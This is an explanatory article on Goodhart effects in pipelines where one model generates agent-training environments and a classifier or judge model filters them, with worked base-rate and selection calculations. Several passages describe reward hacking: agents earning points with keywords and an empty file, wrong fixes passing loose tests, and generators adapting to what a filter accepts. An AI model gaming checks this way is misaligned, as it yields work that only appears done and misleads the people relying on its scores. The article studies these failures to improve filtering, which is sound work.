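# Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects in classifier-filtered generation

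## What does a filter do in a generated-environment pipeline, and how can it go wrong?

A Goodhart effect occurs when people select or optimise for a measurable stand-in and it stops tracking what they wanted. This happens in the production of training material for AI agents, where developers have one model write practice tasks in bulk and use a classifier, often another language model, to decide which tasks to keep. The classifier makes mistakes, and under some conditions wrongly accepted tasks make up much of the kept set.

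An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, calling tools, editing files and reading the results. An environment gives the agent a task to practise on, somewhere to act and a way of scoring the attempt. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) formally defines an environment as a system with hidden states, permitted actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, observations for the agent, and a reward. A typical environment consists of a bug report, a copy of the faulty program in a sealed container, and a suite of tests that the repaired program has to pass.

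The *generator* is the model that writes candidate environments. The *filter* accepts or rejects them, and may be a trained classifier, a language model acting as judge, or an automated check. The designers' *goal* is to get environments that work and that teach the agent something. Every filter measures a *proxy* instead of the goal itself, such as whether a reference solution runs or whether a judge model gives high marks. The designers hope that environments that score well on the proxy also meet the goal.

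### From a request to a training task

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the parts of a generated-environment pipeline. Its pipeline builds office-style tasks (email, calendars, support tickets) for agents that operate a computer through tools.

1. A user types a request, such as ten email tasks of medium difficulty. A language model splits the request into units: actions the agent must perform, objects that must exist, constraints it must respect.
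2. The generator writes the task description, picks the tools, fills a mock inbox or calendar with invented data, and writes weighted scoring rules.
3. The filter runs a format check (every field present, weights summing to one, no action both required and forbidden), a coverage check (every unit of the request appears somewhere in the environment) and a feasibility check, in which a language model looks for impossible tasks, such as one that asks the agent to fetch tomorrow's emails.
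4. If a candidate fails any check, the system generates it again, up to three times, and then discards it.
5. The survivors go into isolated containers, where agents attempt them and the scoring rules turn each attempt into a number.

Li and colleagues use the environments that pass their filter mainly to test agents, but they also offer the pipeline for training them. Its appeal is that it saves time and money. They produced 1,040 environments in 18 hours for about $80, while writing a single task by hand takes an estimated two hours.

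Other filters often score tasks instead of running a checklist. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether models can build their own software tools, used one language model to write tasks and another to score each from 1 to 5 on quality, realism, verifiability and stability. It kept a task only if all four scores were above 3 and the judge also called it solvable. Three annotators then spent two weeks re-checking every instance by hand. That is feasible for the benchmark's 2,150 tasks but hard to imagine for *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which generated scientific-computing environments from public code repositories and kept 97,659 of them.

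POSEIDON also has a filter that gives the generator feedback. When the validator, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rejects a candidate, it sends back a diagnosis and suggested revisions, and the generator can resubmit for up to three rounds. Of the candidates that failed the first round, 49.4% were accepted this way. Some of them were really repaired, but others may only have been adjusted to fit what the validator accepts, and the acceptance count doesn't show how many.

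Sometimes the environment is itself a model. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents without running any of the code. The agents browse and edit real files, but one language model predicts what a program would have printed, and another predicts the test report and decides whether the run passes. *SWE-World* also uses the second model as a filter, keeping only the practice runs that this model marks as successful. If the model gives a wrong verdict, there is no real test run to expose the error.

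### How many bad environments get through

In this section, a candidate is good if an agent can complete its task and the score rewards completing that task and nothing else. Otherwise it is bad. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 12.4 defects per site in 500 websites that a language model had written. The defects included dead links, placeholder text, prices that contradicted each other across pages, and forms without the button that the task required. Missing controls and workflow steps were among the rarer defects but the most likely to make a task impossible.

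Three quantities decide how many bad candidates survive a filter:

- the base rate *p*, the share of good candidates among everything generated;
- the true-accept rate *t*, the share of good candidates that the filter accepts;
- the false-accept rate *f*, the share of bad candidates that the filter accepts (papers usually call it the false-positive rate).

Out of *N* candidates, *Np* are good and the filter accepts *Npt* of those. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are bad and it accepts *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of them. Divide the accepted bad candidates by everything accepted, and *N* cancels:

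bad share = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to machine-written solutions to mathematics problems, with *t* set to 1. Because *N* cancels, generating ten times as many candidates gives a bigger training set with the same proportion of bad examples, as long as the three rates stay the same.

Take 1,000 candidates and a filter that accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

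| | *p* = 60% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates | 600 | 100 |
| Bad candidates | 400 | 900 |
| Good candidates accepted | 540 | 90 |
| Bad candidates accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Bad share | 40 / 580 = 6.9% | 90 / 180 = 50% |

The filter is the same in both columns. The generator differs, or perhaps only the difficulty of what the designers asked it for. When a team moves on to harder environments, its bad share can rise from 7% to 50% without the filter getting any worse.

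For comparison with these base rates, Zhang and colleagues found that 48.6% of the raw tasks on their synthetic websites were feasible. That falls between the two columns, though feasible is a weaker condition than good. At that base rate, the illustrative filter would leave 10.5% of accepted tasks bad. Their system reached 94.8% feasible tasks, but it repaired defects as well as detecting them, so acceptance rates alone cannot explain the gain.

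For *t* and *f*, 90% and 10% look generous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, cites a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It also cites a stricter one, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but threw out 39.2% of the right ones. SWE-World supplies another case. Against real test runs, the larger version of its verdict model had an accuracy of 77.0%, a precision of 78.0% (the share of accepted fixes that were correct) and a recall of 80.7% (the same thing as *t*). Those figures together imply that about 55% of the fixes in the trial were correct and that the model accepted about 27% of the wrong ones. Putting each pair of rates into the formula gives:

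| Filter | *t* | *f* | Bad share at *p* = 60% | Bad share at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative filter | 90% | 10% | 7% | 50% |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 84% | 34% | 21% | 78% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 61% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| SWE-World verdict model | 81% | about 27% | 18% | 75% |

These filters judged answers and bug fixes, which are simpler than whole environments, so the table shows only plausible magnitudes. It does show why a precision figure published for one batch may not hold for another. Precision is one minus the bad share, and it depends on *p* as much as on the filter. The SWE-World model's 78% would fall to about 25% on a batch where one fix in ten was correct. AceMath-7B-RM does far better than the other filters in both columns but discards almost two in five good candidates, which is tolerable when candidates are easy to generate.

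POSEIDON is unusual in having a direct measurement of the bad share. Expert reviewers who could not see the validator's decisions examined 600 of the accepted environments, and 573 met every criterion. The other 27 failed something or could not be conclusively verified, so the bad share by that standard was at most 4.5% in the sample. That is a good result, but an audit of accepted environments alone cannot show how well the validator told good candidates from bad, because that also depends on how many of the candidates were good. If half were good, the validator must have accepted good candidates about 21 times as readily as bad ones, and if a tenth were good, about 190 times as readily.

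### Goodhart's law and its variants

The values of *t* and *f* often change with the candidates being filtered, although the formula treats them as fixed properties of the filter. Goodhart's law describes this problem. The false-accept rate that developers measured last month applies to last month's candidates, and the pipeline may since have moved on to different ones, or to candidates shaped by the filter itself.

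Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to the short history in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Goodhart's remark did not specify how the breakdown happens, but Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them further. In the paper's basic model, someone who cannot observe the goal *G* applies a filter that keeps every case whose proxy *M* reaches a threshold *c*. The judge in Tool-Genesis, with its cut-off above 3, is a direct instance of this model. Garrabrant's running example is basketball, with height as the proxy for ability.

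**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In the simplest model, *M* equals *G* plus a random error, so cases with a very high *M* tend to have a high *G* and a large positive error. Height, for example, is a proxy for basketball ability, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player who is six foot three. In a pipeline, the candidates with large positive errors are ones the filter would have misjudged anyway, and selection gathers them into the kept set. How fast they accumulate depends on the distribution of the noise.

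**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection or drift leads to cases where the learned link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height may predict athletic ability within the usual range, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The same problem can arise in a pipeline when developers tune a judge on short tasks and then use it on fifty-step ones, where the features it relied on may mean something different or nothing.

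In **adversarial Goodhart**, another agent adapts to the proxy and so breaks its link to the goal. For example, if height is the proxy for basketball ability, aspiring professionals can lie about their height. In a pipeline, the other agent is the generator, which can learn what the filter accepts from rejection messages or from training on its own accepted outputs.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the pipeline, this happens when a generator pads its task descriptions because long descriptions have tended to come with good tasks.

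A generator can cause an adversarial Goodhart effect without having a hostile plan. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category, after the (possibly legendary) story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had started breeding them. The breeders wanted the payment and had no objection to the policy. Similarly, a generator whose training rewards acceptance need not represent the filter, or anything else, as an opponent.

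Causal Goodhart gets less attention than the other variants in the study of filters because, as Garrabrant originally pointed out, it disappears when people only select cases by their proxy value and do not intervene to change that value. A filter that only accepts or rejects candidates does not change them. If long descriptions pass because they are long, that is a correlation error, which the regressional or extremal account covers.

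An intervention requires something that rewrites candidates, which in these pipelines is the generator. ClawEnvKit's coverage check shows how this could happen. The check counts a requested object as present if it appears in the mock data, the task description or a scoring rubric. If the generator isn't told about the coverage requirement, a task that names all the requested objects is probably about them. But the generator's instructions require it to cover every unit, and a passing mention in a rubric is the easiest way to comply. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an agent carrying out causal Goodhart in response to an incentive, which is how they describe the ordinary cobra effect. It therefore makes sense to study it as part of the generator's adaptation to the filter.

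Other boundaries between the effects are also blurred. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the effects often occur together, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* points out that their distinctions between cases are not fully formalised. For example, a generator may adapt to a filter by producing environments on which the filter is unreliable, which is both an extremal and an adversarial effect.

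### Properties that the filter never tests

One common failure, the *criterion gap*, fits none of these variants neatly. It occurs when a property matters to the goal but the filter does not test it at all.

The clearest measured case comes from software repair. Nearly all builders of training sets in that field check that the tests fail on the buggy program and pass once the reference fix is in place. This shows that the tests can tell the bug from the reference fix, but not whether they would also pass a wrong fix. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 21,099 tasks from three public datasets, of which 17,861 passed the standard check. An agent wrote plausible but incorrect fixes and ran them through the same scorer that training would use. On 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that had passed the check, a wrong fix written from the bug report alone earned full reward.

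The check worked without error on these tasks but tested for less than the goal required, so the 30% is not noise in the filter. A filter that ignores a defect accepts candidates with and without it at the same rate, so for that defect *f* equals *t* in the formula, and the bad share reduces to 1 − *p*. The proportion of loose tests is therefore the same after filtering as before, and repeating the check doesn't change it. Because the gap between the check and the goal exists before any filtering, this failure doesn't require selection pressure, a change in the material, or a generator that adapts.

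One could still squeeze it into the taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss goals that depend on several causes of which the metric captures only some, and they file the missing cause as additional noise, hence as worsened regressional Goodhart. That is defensible as statistics. For someone running a pipeline it hides the useful fact, which is that this "noise" has a name and one can write a test for it. Liu and colleagues did so. They tightened the tests on 4,889 of the affected tasks, then trained one model on the original versions and another on the tightened ones, with everything else the same. On a benchmark of real bugs, the model with the tightened tests scored 59.1% after 200 training steps, while the other had not got beyond 55.5% by step 350. (Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run each, so the exact margin deserves some caution.)

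ClawEnvKit has a similar gap. All of its 1,040 environments are valid, which follows almost automatically from discarding the invalid ones. Li and colleagues separately had a language model rate *coherence*, meaning whether the tools suffice for the task and whether the scoring rules capture what the task asks for or something an agent could satisfy without doing it. The average was 0.59 out of 1. This is an average rating, so it doesn't show what share of the environments are bad, and a human-written benchmark scored lower, at 0.51, partly because the judge could not see its scoring code. But one published example asks the agent to recover a corrupted database, and half of the points depend on five words appearing in the agent's report ("journal" and "checkpoint" among them) and on a file existing at a given path. An agent could earn that half with a few sentences and an empty file, and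 none of the three checks tests for this.

### Why the cause matters

Suppose an audit finds that 10% of the kept environments are bad. In pipeline A, half of the candidates were good and the filter had *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%, which gives 10%. In pipeline B, 90% of the candidates were good and the rest had a defect that the filter does not test for, which also gives 10%. Pipeline C is like A, except that *f* was 2% when the developers measured it and has since risen to 10%, either because the generator started producing unfamiliar kinds of tasks or because it learned what the filter accepts.

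Suppose each pipeline adds a second filter with the same rates as the first and keeps only what both accept. If the two filters err independently, the bad share in pipeline A drops from 10% to about 1.2%. In pipeline B, it stays at 10% if the second filter applies the same criteria. In pipeline C, the result depends on whether the second filter shares the first one's blind spots. If the generator is learning from rejections, the result also depends on how long it takes to learn the second filter.

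## How much error does selection alone let through?

Suppose the generator keeps producing candidates from the same distribution whether the last one passed or failed the filter, as in pipeline A above. For a given base rate, the share of accepted candidates that are bad then depends on the distribution of the filter's errors and on how strictly the pipeline selects.

### Proxy equals goal plus noise

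Each candidate has a true quality *G*, and the filter gives it a score *M* = *G* + *e*, where the error *e* averages zero and is independent of *G*. We assume for now that *G* and *e* both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, with *G* centred on μ.

What quality should one expect from a candidate that scored *m*? By Bayes' theorem, the probability of quality *g* given that score is proportional to the probability of quality *g* times the probability of an error of exactly *m* − *g*. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its peak lies where (*g* − μ) / Var(*G*) = (*m* − *g*) / Var(*e*). Solving for *g* gives

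expected quality = μ + (*m* − μ) × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*e*))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The rest comes from luck, which tends to inflate high scores.

For example, suppose quality averages 50 and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 10. The fraction is then one half. A candidate that scores 70 has an expected quality of 60 and an expected error of 10, while one that scores 90 has an expected quality of 70 and an expected error of 20. A candidate counts as good if its quality is at least 60, so the base rate is 16%. The table shows the effect of a fixed pass mark.

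| Pass mark | Candidates kept | Mean score of kept | Mean quality of kept | Mean error of kept | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 84% |
| 60 | 24% | 68.3 | 59.2 | 9.2 | 55% |
| 70 | 7.9% | 76.4 | 63.2 | 13.2 | 34% |
| 80 | 1.7% | 85.1 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 15% |
| 90 | 0.2% | 94.2 | 72.1 | 22.1 | 5% |

Raising the pass mark increases the selected error, which is the gap between score and quality among the kept candidates. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided", which is true of the gap. A stricter pass mark still improves the quality of the kept candidates, but it also discards more of them.

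The score also becomes less informative among the candidates that pass the filter. Across all candidates in the example, score and quality have a correlation of 0.71, but among those that score 80 or more it is only 0.31. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this case "benign", because the correlation falls towards zero while the goal keeps rising. So the filter may still be working even if an auditor finds that the judge's scores hardly predict quality among the candidates it kept.

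*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". In a pipeline, that means shrinking each score towards the average, as the formula does. If all the candidates come from one population, this removes the bias from the quality estimates but doesn't change the ranking, so the same candidates survive. If they come from populations that differ, it changes the selection, which is the base-rate effect applied to scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the generator's harder themes average 40 instead of 50. A score of 70 on one of those themes implies an expected quality of 55 and a 76% chance that the candidate is bad, compared with 50% for the same score on an ordinary theme.

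The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to treating regressional Goodhart as a case of Goodhart's law, because the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong, while regressional Goodhart just describes the unavoidable error of choosing by an imperfect measure. This seems about right for normal, independent errors, since the relationship between the measure and the target doesn't break down, but it is less convincing for other kinds of error.

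### When a few errors are very large

The table depends on normal curves, which make very large errors extremely rare. A real filter could be fairly accurate on most candidates and wildly wrong on a few. If one candidate in a hundred in the example, whatever its quality, gets 60 undeserved points, the mean quality of the kept set is 61.7 at a pass mark of 70, 61.2 at 80 and 55.3 at 90, down from 63.2, 67.5 and 72.1. At a pass mark of 90, four out of five kept candidates passed because of the flaw. The strictest setting now gives the worst results of the three, even though all three use the same generator and filter.

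In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the effect of selection depends on the noise. When goal and noise are both normal, the expected goal keeps rising as selection tightens. When the goal has an upper limit and the noise is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. With power-law noise, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, the expected goal rises at first, then falls sharply back to the average of the unselected candidates.

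The fall happens because power-law errors larger than *x* exceed *x*, on average, by an amount proportional to *x*. A mediocre candidate needs a larger error than a good one to clear a high pass mark, so the mediocre candidates that clear it tend to do so by more and outscore the good ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, the strictest safe cutoff is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to power-law noise and a bounded goal. In the table above, the top 0.2% were still the best set even though the correlation was only 0.71. The rule is also less strict when the goal is heavy-tailed too. In one of their examples with power laws on both sides, selection became unsafe only around the top one in four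 million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of both outcomes for a rising pass mark. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal among the survivors returns to the unselected average. If the noise's tail thins out faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper bound, the average goal grows without limit. Roughly, when both parts of a score are light-tailed, each usually contributes to a very high score, while a heavy-tailed part can supply nearly all of it alone.

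Both theorems assume that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. A footnote of theirs describes a judge that makes no mistakes on clearly good or clearly bad items but is very noisy on the middling ones. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Items within one standard deviation of the mean get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest get none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Still, working the example through gives a mean quality of 0.74 among the survivors at a pass mark of 1, and only 0.34 at a pass mark of 3, because by then nearly all of the survivors are lucky middling items. (At extreme pass marks the mean creeps up towards 1, not to the 0 that the footnote gives.)

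*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption in two cases. For normal variables with covariance *c* between quality and error, the slope in the formula becomes (Var(*G*) + *c*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*e*) + 2*c*). The paper assumes that quality varies more than error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. If the errors in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of −0.8 with quality, the filter would tend to overrate the worst candidates, and each extra point of score would lower expected quality by about a quarter of a point, even without heavy tails. The second case is heavy-tailed, with the largest errors falling on the worst candidates, and strict selection drives quality down to its minimum.

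Kwa and colleagues examined two openly released reward models, which are trained to score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, it was unclear whether its scores were normally distributed, but the smaller model's looked normal. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none extreme enough to matter. The scores are therefore probably light-tailed, which makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely but is little evidence about whether the errors depend on quality.

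Most filters in environment pipelines give a yes or no, or a score from 1 to 5. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic result, since no single error can be arbitrarily large. But false accepts can still be common. If a judge gives the top score to one in ten bad candidates, no pass mark can remove them.

### A fixed pass mark and the best of N

If a pipeline's pass mark is fixed, processing more candidates yields more survivors but doesn't make selection stricter. In the example, a pass mark of 80 leaves a mean error of 17.5 points whether the pipeline processes a thousand candidates or a million.

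Keeping only the top scorer out of *N* is different because the score needed to win rises with *N*. With normal errors, the best of 10 candidates scores 71.8 on average, of which 10.9 points are luck. The best of 1,000 scores 95.8, of which 22.9 points are luck. Its expected quality is still higher (72.9 against 60.9), so generating more candidates helps. If one candidate in a hundred also has the flaw that adds 60 points to its score, about ten of the 1,000 will have it, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. The pipeline is then in effect picking the best of ten candidates rather than 1,000.

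Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of best-of-*n* selection, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. A fixed generator then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and they used the gold model to score the answer that the proxy had scored highest.

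The gold score first rose with *n* and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of picked answers has moved from the distribution of all answers. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, the curve

gold score = *d* (α − β*d*)

fitted the results, where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. They chose this form on data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores held up for longer.

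Gao and colleagues derived the same shrinkage formula as above, for a normal goal with noise that is either normal or confined to a narrow range. Under that formula, the true score can only rise with the proxy score. Since the true score fell, they concluded that the noise broke those assumptions or that another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They thought it was mostly the extremal kind, in which heavily selected answers are unlike anything in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in other reward models and proposed that errors and quality depend on each other. The two explanations are compatible. If unfamiliar answers are often bad and the proxy overrates them, then using the proxy outside its training data makes error and quality dependent.

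Best-of-*n* does not adapt the generator to the proxy, so the experiment shows that selection alone can make the output worse. This result is more relevant to pipelines that select harder. Best-of-5 has a divergence of 0.8, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for the strongest selection in the experiment. A pipeline that draws a handful of candidates per theme is near the start of the curve, where the gold score was still rising.

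### Errors redrawn at each call and errors fixed to the item

A proxy reward model like Gao's gives the same answer the same score every time, so its error is *fixed to the item*. A language model acting as judge usually writes its verdict with some randomness, so part of its error is *redrawn* at each call. The total error *e* is the sum of the fixed and redrawn parts. Repeating the call can reveal and average out only the redrawn part.

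Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the redrawn part for one kind of judge, a language model that decides whether an agent has completed its task. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, generated 1,000 environments for these tasks, such as a shop or a booking service, with databases and tools. They had each of three models judge the same 100 agent attempts, five times per attempt. The last column below is an estimate from their figures.

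| Judge | Attempts with five identical verdicts | Pairs of verdicts on the same attempt that agree | Single verdicts that depart from the judge's own majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 95.5% | about 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 91.8% | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 76.3% | 88.1% | about 7% |

When verdicts had four possible categories instead of two ("completed" or "not completed"), the share of attempts with five identical verdicts dropped to between 65% and 83%.

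GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict every time on nine out of ten attempts. The two agreement figures together imply that its verdicts split three to two on nearly half of the rest, which is close to chance. The redrawn error of such a judge therefore matters mainly for borderline cases.

Wang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the judge is reliable enough for training, which is reasonable as far as randomness goes. But the study measured agreement, not correctness, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict five times counts as perfectly consistent. The false-accept rates given earlier ranged from 2% to 34%. They come from other filters and tasks, so we can't simply subtract the rate of inconsistent verdicts from them. But if a judge had a false-accept rate in the upper part of that range and only a few per cent of its verdicts changed between runs, it would repeat most of its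 errors on every run.

Agent World Model also contains a filter that would repeat almost all of its errors if it checked the same code again, because running the same code twice normally gives the same result. The pipeline runs each generated component and, if it fails, sends the error message back for another try, up to five times. When two language models later inspected 100 finished environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, and they judged that the bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. Many of the bugs involved unusual inputs, which a simple test run would not cover however often it was repeated.

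Fixed errors in trained classifiers come partly from small training sets. Suppose that 50% of tasks with a calendar tool are good, and that a classifier learns this rate from 25 labelled examples. The standard error of its estimate is 10 percentage points. Depending on the sample, the classifier will score every calendar task too high or every one too low. With 2,500 examples, the standard error would be 1 point.

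Gao and colleagues observed this on a larger scale. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much data helped substantially. The gold model labelled every pair by a fixed rule, so careless labelling caused none of these effects.

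Noisy labels add to the problem in real training sets. When a tired annotator marks a broken task as fine, the mistake is random, and the same annotator might have caught it an hour earlier. Training turns it into a fixed error, because the classifier learns from the recorded label and applies it to every similar task. More labels will dilute random mistakes like this, but not a mistake that all the annotators share, such as passing tasks without running the tests.

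### Retrying until something passes

Many pipelines regenerate a rejected candidate until a version passes. These retries can raise the share of accepted outputs that are bad, even if the generator learns nothing from the rejections and the filter's error rates stay the same.

The filter from the earlier tables accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Suppose the designers want one environment for each of many themes. Half of the themes are easy, meaning 60% of candidates are good, and half are hard, meaning 10% are good. Each candidate has a 58% chance of passing if its theme is easy and an 18% chance if it is hard. Among the environments that pass, 6.9% are bad for easy themes and 50% are bad for hard ones, as before.

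If the pipeline makes one attempt at each theme, 76% of the environments that pass come from easy themes and the bad share is 17%. If it retries every theme until an environment passes, each theme contributes one environment, so easy and hard themes have equal weight and the bad share is 28%.

| Attempts allowed per theme | Easy themes filled | Hard themes filled | Overall bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
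| 1 | 58% | 18% | 17% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 21% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 86% | 27% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 28% |

Rejection removed bad candidates and also kept hard themes scarce in the final set, but retrying undoes that scarcity. Environments that pass only on later attempts are especially likely to be bad, because mostly hard themes are left by then. Of the environments that first pass on the fifth attempt, 42% are bad.

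This calculation assumes a fresh candidate each time. If the generator resubmits the *same* candidate, the result depends on whether the filter's errors are fixed or redrawn on each call. If they are fixed, the verdict never changes, so resubmitting has no effect. If they are entirely redrawn, a bad candidate with a 10% chance of acceptance per call has a 41% chance of getting through within five calls. A generator that makes only cosmetic changes between attempts is in nearly the same situation. Redrawn errors therefore do more damage than fixed ones in a loop that stops at the first acceptance, even though they look milder.

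*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies the same loop with programming problems. A model writes solutions until one passes the unit tests of a standard benchmark, and a much larger set of hidden tests then checks whether that solution is correct. Accuracy on a problem can't exceed the share of passing solutions that are correct, however many attempts the model gets. In the example above, that ceiling is 50% for a hard theme.

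Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower ceilings, because more of their passing solutions were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. False positives also became more frequent as the number of attempts grew, even though each sample was independent of the last, because the problems fell into two clusters, one easy and one hard. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a wrong solution was more likely to be the first to pass. The increase varied a lot between models (it was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama family), and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

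The paper also examines when to stop making further attempts. If a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, five attempts or fewer were best for all four of the plotted models, even with free computing. In the theme example, the same ratio means stopping after one attempt. Another attempt is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% of the environments it adds are bad, and that share is 17% for the first attempt and 23% for the second. If a bad environment does only as much harm as a good one does good, stopping early is never worthwhile.

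Most of the difference between weak and strong models came from a subset of problems with poor unit tests. Unit tests normally return the same result for the same code, so these errors were fixed and tied to particular problems. The ceiling is therefore lowest on problems with the loosest tests, and a filter's average error rate can hide a few themes on which retrying mostly produces false accepts. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same bottleneck when developers build training sets by generating and filtering, though they tested only the selection of solutions and did not train a model on the results.

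## What happens when generation moves beyond what the filter was trained to judge?

The calculations so far assumed a fixed mix of candidates. In practice the mix changes when a team switches to a newer generator, asks for longer tasks, or trains the generator on its own accepted output. The filter's errors on unfamiliar candidates are extremal Goodhart effects, which Manheim and Garrabrant divide into two forms.

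### An oversimplified rule and a change of regime

In *model insufficiency*, the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the filter has learned only an approximation that works within the range of the training data. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a model leaves out the higher-order terms of a curve because they are small in the observed region. Selection then moves to a region where those terms are large.

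Suppose any two steps of a task have a 0.1% chance of contradicting each other, and one contradiction makes the task impossible. A 3-step task has 3 pairs of steps and a 10-step task has 45, so 99.7% of 3-step tasks and 95.6% of 10-step tasks are possible. A filter trained on tasks with 3 to 10 steps could learn a straight line that falls about 0.6 percentage points per step, and it would never be off by more than a point on those tasks. For 50-step tasks, the line predicts that 72% are possible, but they have 1,225 pairs of steps, so only 29% are.

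In a *change of regime*, the filter's rule is correct in the range where the filter learned it, but a different process operates outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, a judge model that can only read the first part of a long environment catches contradictions in small environments but misses them in the later files of large ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. A filter that runs each reference solution once can fail in a comparable way. One run is usually enough if the environment holds fixed data, because a solution that works once will normally work every time. But if the generator starts writing environments in which several programs run at once, the same solution may pass on one run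 and fail on the next.

More labels could help with only one of the two forms. Enough labels on short tasks could in principle reveal the rule about pairs of steps, because the same rule applies to long tasks. But labels on fixed-data environments would never reveal how often solutions fail when programs run side by side.

### Why a measured false-accept rate does not carry over

Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the filter accepts candidate *x*. Let *b*₀(*x*) be the share of *x* among the bad candidates on which developers measured the filter, and *b*₁(*x*) its share among the bad candidates that the generator produces now. The false-accept rate is an average of *a*(*x*), so

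old rate = Σ *b*₀(*x*) *a*(*x*)

new rate = Σ *b*₁(*x*) *a*(*x*) = Σ *b*₀(*x*) × [*b*₁(*x*) / *b*₀(*x*)] × *a*(*x*)

The new rate is the old rate with each candidate weighted by how much more common it has become.

| Defect | Filter accepts | Share of old bad candidates | Share of new bad candidates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Contradictory instructions | 30% | 20% | 80% | 4 |

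The filter is unchanged, but its false-accept rate rises from 10% to 25%. Its true-accept rate can also change.

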